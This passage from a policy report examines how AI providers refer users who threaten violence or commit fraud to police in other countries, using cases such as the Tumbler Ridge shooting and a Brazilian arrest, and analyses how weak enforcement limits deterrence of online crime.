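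The provider should also record, by country, how long accounts last after the first sign of misuse, how many banned people it recognises when they return, and how soon it recognises them. Published reports leave these figures out. The provider will miss some returns, as OpenAI did, and so overestimate how well its bans work. It can estimate how many it misses by using the trial described earlier, in which it bans paid testers who then try to get back in.

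## Reporting users to police across borders

A banned offender remains free unless the police arrest them. The provider has to refer the case to the police, often when the person is in a country where it has no staff. Foreign police may mishandle the referral, but it can also fail before it reaches them.

### What the provider has to decide

OpenAI's test is whether a risk is credible and imminent, meaning that the user appears serious and close to acting. If a case shows signs of serious harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. A case can meet the test even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing, which is sensible because few people type out a complete plan. But OpenAI's post doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't predict which cases would meet the test.

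The provider must then work out where the user is. Users can disguise a network address and buy a foreign phone number for cents, so the conversation is often better evidence. Someone threatening his former wife may mention her street, her employer or the school their children attend. If the clues conflict, the provider should say so in the referral, because a wrong location presented as certain could send armed officers to a stranger's home.

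Deciding which police to contact is harder abroad than at home. A local police station can reach the suspect fastest, but its officers may not speak English or believe a caller from San Francisco. A national cybercrime unit is more likely to understand the report but may take days to find the right station. If the target and the suspect live in different countries, police in the target's country can protect the target even though they can't arrest the suspect.

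American law also affects what a provider can send. The Stored Communications Act lets companies that handle other people's messages disclose the contents to a governmental entity, which it defines as an American one, in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear whether the Act covers chatbot conversations. A cautious lawyer might therefore send the file to the FBI and let the FBI contact the foreign police.

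OpenAI's policy on government requests for data, in force since January 2026, requires American authorities to have a subpoena or similar order for details such as a name, and a warrant for the content of conversations (OpenAI, 2026). The policy doesn't cover referrals that OpenAI initiates. For those, a reasonable file would contain the threatening passages with the model's replies, the times, the evidence for the user's identity and location, and the name of the person in danger. It would leave out the rest of the user's chat history, which may include illnesses and political views.

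Someone at the provider must also be available to answer police questions after the file is sent. The police may want to know whether the user has logged in since, and if he plans to act within days, they need the answer before then. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised, at the request of Canadian ministers, that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with the country's police. A provider would do better to find such contacts before it needs them.

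### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring detected activity related to gun violence on a user's account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

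OpenAI admits that it banned the account but did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not doing so. The company says the conversations justified a ban but fell short of its higher internal threshold for a referral. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the lawyer 정 (2026) separates these admissions from what the plaintiffs still have to prove, including how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, and whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

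British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI has refused the province's request for the shooter's chats, which remain secret, so nobody outside the company can say whether a careful reviewer should have called the police.

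Even so, the admitted facts show a problem with requiring a threat to be "imminent". Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the killings. If, in June, the user was thinking about an attack but had no date in mind, a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still not made a referral. A provider needs a second route for threats to life that are credible but not yet urgent, such as a call to a police threat-assessment team that can visit without making an arrest.

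A referral might not have been enough, because the RCMP would have received a foreign company's account of some conversations and might have found no crime to charge. The province's filing claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is possible but hard to prove. The police never had the chance to act, although Canada has a national force that could have sent someone to the house.

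O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI would refer the same account today. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister wanted the company to go further and reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Such a review could find people whom the old threshold missed, but it could also give the RCMP hundreds of old conversations from people who were only briefly angry.

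Lawsuits may further lower the threshold for reporting users. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that survivors and victims' families had brought 37 claims by September. In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). 정 describes the opposite risk under South Korean law, where a provider that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators may have to defend itself under the privacy statute. If courts penalise failures to report more heavily than needless reports, providers will send police more weak cases to sort through.

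The parties also disagree about which country's courts should decide. OpenAI wants the victims' claims heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses are and whose police, schools and gun laws are involved. The province's attorney general says she filed in California because OpenAI made its decision there. Any provider that reviews conversations from around the world in one city is likely to face the same dispute.

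### How a report reached a farm in Brazil

In June 2026, cybercrime police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old man in a rural district of São Gabriel da Palha. They accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. He had written about the plan in ChatGPT. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), OpenAI had sent the records to the FBI, which had alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice and Public Security.

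The police arrived on 19 June, one day before the man allegedly meant to act, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. The published accounts don't establish when OpenAI first flagged him, so we can't tell whether the police arrived two days after that or whether it took most of the two months he allegedly spent discussing the plan.

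The BBC reported on the case in September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, summarises that report, relying on a Kyrgyz news site that cited it. The man was also accused of discussing attacks on police officers. He spent 54 days in custody at the start of the court process and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

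That objection is serious whatever the truth about this man. The meaning of "How would he do it?" depends on whether it follows a request for help with a crime novel or a refusal. The model's replies could show that it had prompted him to continue a story, or that he had ignored its advice to seek help. They could also embarrass the provider, which is a good reason not to let the provider choose which half of a conversation the police see.

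Besides willing police, the arrest required a Brazilian ministry that the FBI could contact and that could find the right state force. That force also needed a cybercrime unit whose officers could connect an account with a man on a farm and get there in time. If any of these agencies had left the file until after the weekend, the warning would have arrived too late. The case was also easy for police anywhere to understand because it involved a named child and a date.

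OpenAI chose this case as an example of a successful referral, so it probably isn't typical. Its other example was a cyberstalking case in Florida, where no foreign ministry had to pass on the report. This seems to be the case described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, in which police arrested a man after a report from OpenAI. Neither example shows how a referral fares in a country without a cybercrime unit or a working contact with the FBI.

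### Over 200 referrals, to whom?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and claims that they are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company doesn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many arrests resulted, or how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter. The total may reflect the lower referral threshold that OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge, but nobody can check this without an earlier count.

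Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 200 referrals concern people who would have attacked someone. Police then get 20 chances to prevent an attack, but they also question 180 people who would have done nothing. Most of the 180 would face only unpleasant questioning in a country with careful police, but where officers beat suspects, those referrals could do more harm than the other 20 prevent.

The breakdown of referrals by country matters as much as the total of 200. If 190 went to American police, OpenAI has a domestic programme with a few foreign cases, and planners should assume it offers almost no protection in Kenya or Cambodia. If half went abroad, OpenAI must already know a great deal about which authorities respond, and that knowledge would be more useful to other providers than the total.

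OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The report will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI hasn't promised referral counts by country. A useful table would show how far referrals progressed in each country, or at least each region. OpenAI could combine countries where the numbers are so small that they might identify a person.

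### Child-abuse reports and the people who read them

Referrals about child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. US law requires providers to report apparent cases to NCMEC, the national clearing house. According to OpenAI, a report may include information about the user and the child as well as the illegal content.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records that the company made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That is about eight times Anthropic's 15,079. Together the two companies sent nearly 800 reports a day, while OpenAI made about two referrals a day about violence.

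These are counts of reports, not offenders. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it also counts supplements to earlier reports. The companies' counts may differ because of how many users they have, what features they offer or how hard they look, so a higher count doesn't show that a company has a worse problem.

Most of the reports NCMEC receives concern people outside the United States. In 2023 it received 36.2 million and linked 8.9 million of them to India, 2.7 million to the Philippines and 2.5 million to Bangladesh. Social media and messaging companies sent most of these reports, and AI companies were not yet reporting on their present scale. The country figures are based on where uploads appeared to come from, which a disguised network address can change. Still, a police force already receiving millions of reports a year will hardly notice a few thousand more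 from a chatbot company unless the urgent ones are marked.

There is little evidence on how many reports are useful to police, and most of it comes from rich countries. In 2024, Stanford University researchers who had interviewed police, companies and NCMEC staff reported an estimate that 5% to 8% of reports lead to an arrest. American officers told them they struggled to decide which reports to open first, partly because companies left out basic information. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed about a fifth as child sexual abuse material, while about 11% were false alarms.

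Reports are still useful when few lead to arrests, because one may help police find a child whom nobody was looking for. But a low arrest rate also means that a provider can unintentionally hide an urgent report among routine ones. An officer who opened Anthropic's reports in order would read about 77 others for each one about grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child.

Reports of new abuse images need more attention than matches with known ones. A match shows that somebody has a copy of an image investigators already know about, while a new image may show a child who is still being abused. A new image may also have been generated by a model. An AI provider can often tell whether its own model made an image, and should put this at the top of the report so that officers don't search for a child who doesn't exist.

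Providers can also help the people who read their reports. In November 2026, OpenAI announced support for child-safety investigators and a new detection tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The tool could increase the number of reports if many companies adopt it, so support for investigators should grow at the same rate.

### What INTERPOL found in Africa

INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, surveyed its African members for its *Africa Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2025*. Ninety per cent of the countries said their law enforcement or prosecution capacity needed significant improvement. Ninety-five per cent reported inadequate training, too few resources or a lack of specialised tools.

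Most of the countries lacked basic tools for handling cybercrime. Only 30% had a system for reporting cyber incidents, 29% had a repository for digital evidence and 19% had a database of cyber threats. Without a repository, an officer may save a provider's file on his own computer, where the next officer to investigate the same scammer won't find it.

In the same survey, 86 per cent of countries said their capacity for international cooperation needed improvement, citing slow formal procedures and poor access to data held abroad. Eighty-nine per cent wanted better cooperation with the private sector, where one obstacle was not knowing which channel to use. A provider can help by publishing a contact for police and answering the requests it receives.

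These are governments' descriptions of their own forces, and a force that wants foreign funding has a reason to stress what it lacks. The continental average also hides large differences between countries. Referrals to African police may still be useful, but where no unit can open the file, a message to the bank or the messaging company may protect the victim sooner.

A file for a police force with little capacity should start with the danger, the person at risk and the likely location. The technical records can be attached in a common format. A unit of four detectives will probably achieve more with ten good files a month than with five hundred automatically generated ones.

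### From a referral to evidence

A referral may be enough to start an investigation, but a court usually wants records obtained through a legal procedure. Suppose a Cambodian prosecutor wants the love letters that the man in Phnom Penh wrote with ChatGPT. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, while most others, including this man, have one with its American company.

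OpenAI may accept a foreign order directly if a company in that country would have to obey it and it is consistent with American law and human rights standards. Otherwise the foreign prosecutor must use mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to obtain evidence for it. The prosecutor sends the request to their own government's central authority, usually in the justice ministry, which sends it to the US Department of Justice. American lawyers check it, often ask for more facts, and apply to a court for a warrant. OpenAI then gives the records to the American authorities, who send them back by the same route.

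An American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that mutual legal assistance requests, which police use to get evidence from another country, took about ten months on average. OpenAI preserves data for 90 days when an authority asks and will extend that by another 90. Unless OpenAI agrees to keep the records longer, they could be deleted about four months before an average request is complete. A provider that reports a user to police should preserve the records from that day, without waiting for a request, and keep them long enough for the legal process to finish.

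Inexperienced police may also not know that OpenAI tells users about a government demand before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional, such as when notice could endanger someone. This protects a journalist whose government wants her conversations, but it could also give a fraud ring time to move its money, so police need to know to ask a court for secrecy first.

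Government requests are rising quickly. OpenAI published the 2025 figures in a report and the 2026 figures on its transparency page.

| Type of request to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Data disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account details, such as name and payment records | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

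OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025. The report doesn't give OpenAI's reasons. Some of the requests may not have involved a real emergency, or an officer may have left out something the policy requires, such as why there was no time to get a court order. Either way, police shouldn't assume that calling a request an emergency will get them the data. A referral should therefore include the information officers need on the first day, so they don't have to request it.

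Some treaties make this quicker. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let police in those countries send certain orders directly to American companies. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, has about 80 parties, including the United States, Canada and Brazil. Members must outlaw certain kinds of computer misuse, be able to preserve data quickly for one another and keep a contact point open at all hours. The preservation rule may matter most, because it can stop records from being lost while the formal request moves slowly through two ministries.

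The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could reach countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. States can sign until 31 December 2026, but signing doesn't bind them to the treaty. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so a safeguard plan written now should not rely on it.

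Human rights groups have also criticised the UN treaty because it lets states cooperate on evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, that includes criticising the government or having gay sex. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, but this protects people only if the state chooses to refuse. Faster cooperation helps the widow in Auckland when the police are honest, but it can also help abusive police find a critic sooner.

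### When the police are part of the danger

Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused one user's request for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but it edited reports on covert operations for the same user. OpenAI saw signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In a case like this, the authority that would normally receive a referral about the user may also employ that user.

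OpenAI tests government requests against international human rights law. Its April post on community safety describes no such test for its own referrals to police, although an unlawful arrest is just as harmful when the provider contacted police first. A provider should apply the same test to the requests it receives and the referrals it makes. It should never refer a user for conduct that is criminal only because a government punishes peaceful speech, religion or sexuality.

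For other cases, the choice depends mainly on whether somebody's life is in danger and what is wrong with the police.

| Police where the user lives | Someone's life is in danger | Only money is at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest but short of staff | Refer at once, telephone a named officer, and warn the target if this is safe | Send a short file if the loss is large |
| Controlled by the offenders | Use a national unit or the target's own police, beyond the offenders' reach, and warn the target | Tell police in the victim's country |
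| Likely to torture or persecute | Warn the target first, and give local police only what they need to protect her if nothing else can | Withhold the file |

Reporting through another channel works only if the report doesn't reach the police the provider is trying to avoid. The Brazilian case shows that a report to the FBI can reach police in the user's own country, which was intended there but could be disastrous elsewhere. A provider should state in the report which police force it doesn't want the information shared with, and why. It can't enforce this, so if a leak could get someone killed, it should leave out the user's name or not send the report.

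An AI provider can warn the target without relying on an honest police officer. Apple and Google already notify users they believe government-backed hackers have targeted. An AI provider often knows less about the target, perhaps a first name and a town from the user's messages, and may need a messaging company to deliver the warning. The provider must also consider who else could read the warning. A text message to a shared phone may put a woman in more danger if she lives with the man threatening her. If the target is a young child, the warning has to go to an adult who isn't the suspect.

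The hardest case is a credible threat to kill when the provider can't reach the target and the only available police are brutal. If the evidence is strong and the attack seems close, the provider should give the police the target's name and the time and place of the danger, and ask them to protect her. Officers may still demand the user's identity, and they may be unable to protect her without it. The provider then has to weigh the chance that the user will kill her against the chance that police will torture him or the wrong person. Weak evidence should not be enough for a referral. Someone who writes angrily about killing a president may be joking or in despair, and in some countries a referral could get him killed.

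No reviewer should have to decide alone and without guidance whether to report a user to police in another country. The provider should decide in advance which forces it will not contact, consult people who know the country, and require two senior staff to approve any exception. 정 recommends keeping a record that nobody can alter of the reasons for such decisions and who approved them. The record should also cover decisions not to report, because police will never see those.

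## When the law deters AI misuse and when it does not

Whether the law deters people depends on how likely they think they are to be arrested, and people who commit crimes online often have good reason to think arrest is unlikely.

### Gain, risk and punishment

In the basic model of deterrence, the law deters a person from an offence if G < p × S, where G is what he expects to gain, S is the punishment, and p is his own estimate of the chance that he will receive it. To compare the two sides, we can measure S as the sum of money he would pay to avoid the punishment.

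Since p is the offender's estimate, the true rate of punishment matters only as far as he knows it. If a teenager has no idea that something is a crime, his p is zero, however good the police are. A man who has just watched officers take his neighbour away may greatly overestimate p.

The true chance depends on several steps that must all succeed. The table gives invented figures for two countries. Each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened.

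| Step | Strong enforcement | Weak enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody reports the offence | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Investigators identify the offender | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prosecutors charge him | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A court convicts him | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of conviction per offence | 5% | 0.1% |

If fraud carries two years in prison, the expected penalty per offence is about 36 days in the strong country and 18 hours in the weak one. The weak country would need a 100-year sentence to match the strong one. Even a 20-year sentence would raise its expected penalty only to about a week, so longer sentences can't make up for the missing arrests.

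The same gap appears when the prison sentence is measured in money. The man in Phnom Penh took $40,000 from the widow. At a 5% chance of conviction, the law would deter him if he saw two years in prison as worse than losing $800,000. At a 0.1% chance, he would have to see it as worse than losing $40 million.

A provider can help with the first two steps by reporting offences and supplying records, but the rest depends on prosecutors. If the provider raises both probabilities to 0.5 in the weak country, the chance of conviction rises to 1.25%, a large improvement but still only a quarter of the figure in the strong country.

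In the formula, doubling either p or S doubles the expected penalty, but real offenders don't seem to weigh the two equally. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". According to the institute, even draconian sentences don't deter offenders who think they are unlikely to be caught.

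There are several likely reasons. Someone who is arrested can lose his job and his family's respect, whatever the sentence. The twentieth year of a prison term is too distant to add much fear today. Offenders also tend to know little about the sentence for a particular crime, but they know whether anyone they work with has gone to prison.

Nagin's finding is mainly about the chance of being caught. Even a court that convicts every defendant will deter few people if the police seldom identify offenders. Most of the underlying research covers ordinary crime in rich countries, so it supports the general pattern better than it supports any particular figure for Cambodia.

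### How few online crimes lead to a charge

The best figures on prosecution cover fraud and hacking in general and don't separate out cases involving AI. They are still relevant because a fraudster faces the same police whether or not he uses a chatbot to write his messages.

England and Wales publish unusually detailed data. These figures come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*:

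| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences sent to a police force to investigate | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |
| Charges per 1,000 recorded offences | 4.5 | 1.1 |

For crimes such as theft and violence, the figure that year was 63 per 1,000. The fraud ratios are rough because the Home Office can't match charges to particular offences, and some charges concern earlier years. They are also the latest available, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud while the police move to a new reporting system.

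Most fraud cases drop out before they reach a police force, because a national bureau sends them on only if there is a viable lead. It sent on about 4%. The Home Office explains that offenders often work in gangs, anonymously and from other countries.

Many victims never report a fraud. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in the same year, or about 760 for each charge (a charge rate of 0.13%). The rate in the invented country with weak enforcement is 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the survey doesn't cover frauds against businesses, but it suggests that 5% is far too optimistic for online fraud, even in a country with independent courts.

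The charge rate per offence understates a repeat offender's overall risk of being charged. If each fraud carries a 0.13% chance of a charge and the chances are independent, someone who defrauds 200 people has a 23% chance of being charged at least once. But he has also taken money from 200 people, so the balance between gain and risk for each fraud hasn't changed.

TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* cites a US government report that counted 2,590 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, or about 320 a year. In 2025, the FBI received more than a million complaints of cybercrime.

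In Pakistan, police had arrested 7,020 people for cybercrime since 2020, and courts had convicted 222 of them, or about 3%, according to Dawn's *Cybercrime conviction rate ‘very low’* (2025). The share of all offenders who are convicted is even lower, because most are never arrested. Some cases may still have been open, but officials also blamed the low rate on a lack of capacity.

Professional criminals seem to know how likely they are to be prosecuted. Ken Bagnall, who runs a security company that works with the FBI, told TechTarget that attackers choose their targets and methods largely by "whether prosecution would be difficult". If he is right, the low rates fail to deter offenders and also lead them to choose victims in countries whose police can't reach them.

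### Warning people who search for an attack

Police can sometimes change p without arresting anyone. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at people aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts told them that such attacks are illegal.

*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on British and American targets. Attacks on British targets were rising before the advertising campaign, with a slope of 2.9 on the study's scale. During the campaign they levelled off, with a slope of 0.1, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Attacks on British targets didn't fall, perhaps because existing customers no longer needed to search for a booter and so never saw the adverts.

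The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, as Vu and colleagues point out. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) evaluated seven later campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal. They found mixed effects on the number of attacks and consider the evidence inconclusive. The British result may have been partly luck, or the method may work only under certain conditions.

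Booter customers were probably easy to deter. Many wrongly believed that using a booter was legal, so the adverts could raise p from zero. Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment is the whole explanation. The customers were mostly young, stayed briefly and had weak ties to a scene that even its members mocked. A former booter operator told the researchers that he quit after American police sent him a message, and that he thought many people would take such a warning as a second chance.

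Arrests of booter operators had an effect for only about two weeks, mostly in countries with extradition links to the arresting police. According to the University of Cambridge, prison sentences had no widespread effect because they didn't affect attackers in other countries. Seizing 15 web addresses and arresting three operators in December 2018 reduced attacks by 39% for about two months, but had no significant effect on attacks against Russia.

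This evidence applies to AI only by analogy. A provider could show a similar warning when somebody asks for help with a fake bank page, and it might stop a curious teenager. It probably wouldn't deter the man in Phnom Penh, who already knows that fraud is a crime. The British adverts also named a police agency that does arrest people, and the same words would mean less in a town where nobody can remember an arrest for online fraud.

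News of an arrest could work in a similar way. Many people in Brazil must have learned from the São Gabriel da Palha case that a conversation with ChatGPT can lead to a police visit. This may have discouraged some of them from planning a crime at all. Others may only have been discouraged from using ChatGPT to plan it, since no company would report their conversations with an open-weight model on their own computer. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

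### Arrests and extraditions from Nigeria

Nigeria is a harder test than Britain because the online offender has to be punished from another country. American prosecutors charged three Nigerian men in a sextortion case that ended with the death of a young man in Pennsylvania. In sextortion, an offender obtains sexual images of someone and threatens to publish them unless the victim pays. The accounts of the case don't mention AI, so it too is an analogy for AI misuse.

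Police in Nigeria arrested one of the three, Afeez Olatunji Adewale, on 17 August 2023 during a wider operation with the FBI. He reached the United States two and a half years later, on 13 February 2026. Nigerian authorities, including the country's attorney general, provided help that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) called essential.

The main offender received six years in prison for crimes including cyberstalking and extortion, and a second man received five, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Adewale's five-year sentence closed the case (MyChesCo's *Nigerian Man Gets Five Years in Fatal Sextortion Case*).

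So the law can reach a sextortionist in Nigeria, and the punishment is serious when it does. But the FBI had a strong reason to pursue this case for years because a victim had died. It would probably not have made the same effort for a victim who had paid $500 and survived. An offender who understands this will see little risk in sextortion unless it drives the victim to suicide, when the risk becomes high.

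The delay also makes the punishment less likely to deter other offenders. By the time a court sentenced Adewale, some of the people doing the same thing in 2023 would have stopped, moved or forgotten about the arrest. The case is evidence that punishment is possible, but not that it deters, because the published accounts don't report whether sextortion from Nigeria fell afterwards.

### Where the scam compounds went

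The crackdowns on scam compounds in Southeast Asia are more closely related to AI misuse. OpenAI has linked a network of ChatGPT accounts to the area around Poipet, and in September 2026 police in Phnom Penh let journalists try out image-manipulation software after an operation against scam centres. But the crackdowns are evidence about the scam industry as a whole, and nobody has measured whether they reduced its use of AI.

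Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, after years of international pressure. In August 2026, the government said that no scam compounds remained in the country (ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026).

Amnesty International had reached a very different conclusion in June. It identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026)). The government had intervened at only 24 of them (AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026)).

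The industry may not have grown in proportion to the rise from 53 to 86. Amnesty may have become better at finding compounds, and large ones were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. This splitting could also explain part of the disagreement with the government, because a scam run from a few rented flats may not count as a compound.

Other operations left the country. Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* that the industry was regrouping in Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan, among other places. In late October, a recruiter advertised on a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia, seeking a model to work night shifts in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. A security analyst who has read thousands of such adverts recognised the signs of a romance scam that needs attractive women for video calls.

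The crackdown therefore changed behaviour. Operators saw enough risk in large Cambodian compounds to divide them or move, and both cost money. But they looked for places with less risk instead of giving up fraud, so the crackdown displaced the fraud rather than deterring it. Pakistan's conviction figures suggest why the country might appeal to them.

An AI provider will see this movement in its own data. If it treats Cambodia as high-risk and Timor-Leste as safe, its threat model may be a year out of date. Small operations in flats may also look more like ordinary households than compounds do, because fewer accounts will share a network address.

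### Laws on AI and older laws on fraud

The threat of punishment also depends on having a law to enforce. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries using evidence up to September 2025. It recorded whether each country had a framework for each of 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, safety and access to redress, and whether that framework was legally binding.

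Where a framework covered an area, it was non-binding in 78% of cases in developing economies, compared with 42% in developed ones. Developing economies also covered fewer areas, an average of 4.7 compared with 11.1. These figures imply roughly one area with binding rules in a typical developing country and six in a developed one. Much of the recent difference comes from the EU's AI Act, which accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which protection became enforceable since the previous edition.

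These numbers are a poor measure of how easily someone can misuse AI without breaking the law. The frameworks mostly concern what governments and companies should do with AI, and ordinary fraud law already covers the man in Phnom Penh, whichever software he used to write his letters.

Binding AI rules matter more for newer conduct, such as AI-made sexual images of real adults. Only 49 of the 135 countries had any framework, binding or not, on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. Some developing countries are exceptions, such as Peru, which has a binding decree that prohibits manipulative or deceptive uses of AI.

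Passing a law also does not guarantee that it will be implemented. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 45% of the cases where a developing country had a framework. A reviewer should ask a local lawyer whether the specific conduct is a crime and whether anyone has ever been charged with it. The second answer is more useful for judging deterrence, because a law that nobody uses does not change p.

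### People whom the threat of punishment misses

Some people would not respond to a higher chance of prison even if a country could achieve it.

The UN's human rights office estimates that around 300,000 people work in Southeast Asia's scam industry. Some take the work willingly, but traffickers force many others into it. A possible prison sentence years later won't deter a captive worker who may expect a beating the same evening for refusing to send messages, but it could deter the manager.

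Harsh penalties for everyone in a compound would therefore punish many victims without reducing fraud. Victims can still be in trouble after their release. *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026) describes thousands of foreign workers stranded in Phnom Penh after the crackdown. Scam operators were recruiting experienced workers at the time, and someone with no money or ticket home might take one of these jobs.

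Hackers protected by a state face almost no chance of punishment. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted the alleged administrator of LockBit, a group that locked victims' files and extracted more than $500 million in ransoms. He is believed to be in Russia. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and TechTarget notes that the group has faced indictments but no arrests. For a hacker paid by his own government, refusing to attack may be riskier than attacking.

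A prison sentence also cannot deter an attacker who expects to die, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter may have. If a warning lets police stop such a person before an attack, a plan should count this as a result of the referral, not of deterrence.

### What other countries and companies can do

When the offender's own country doesn't act, others can try to punish him from outside.

Extradition replaces weak prosecutors and courts with stronger ones. Suppose it raises the chance of a charge to 40% in the hypothetical weak country and changes no other step. The chance of conviction rises only from 0.1% to 0.4%, because most victims still don't report the crime and investigators still identify few offenders. Local police also have to make the arrest, so extradition helps most where police are willing to do so but the courts are slow.

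Governments extradite cybercriminals. Georgia extradited a ransomware negotiator, whom an American court sentenced to eight and a half years in May 2026, and Morocco extradited a hacker who was sentenced to three years. But the United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China. According to TechTarget, most of those convicted are mid-level members of criminal groups rather than leaders.

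Offenders can still expose themselves to arrest by travelling, though this threat is small for those who never need to leave home. In another sextortion case, the suspect came from Lagos, but Britain extradited him to the United States (U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Man Extradited to the U.S. After being Indicted for Sextortion*).

A government can sanction people without arresting them, by freezing the assets it can reach and forbidding its citizens and banks to deal with them. The O'Smach Resort on the Cambodian border is a discouraging example. Its owner, the politician Ly Yong Phat, is under American sanctions for rights abuses there. The Thai army seized the complex in December 2025 during a border conflict and later showed it to journalists. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes 157 buildings, scripts for deceiving Americans, and cranes and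 piles of bricks for new construction. The army estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there.

The sanctions did not close the complex, though nobody can know how large it would have grown without them, and it is unclear whether the new buildings were Ly's. Sanctions probably hurt a target more if he keeps money in American banks or wants to do business abroad than if he earns cryptocurrency and spends it at home.

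Governments can also pressure countries that shelter offenders. A US executive order of March 2026 directs the State Department to do this with economic and diplomatic measures. Cambodia's crackdown suggests that such pressure can make a government act, but that it may do less than it announces.

Disrupting a group's computers can cut its income even if its leaders stay free. Police in several countries took down LockBit's servers in February 2024, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. Other groups filled at least some of the gap. The number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025.

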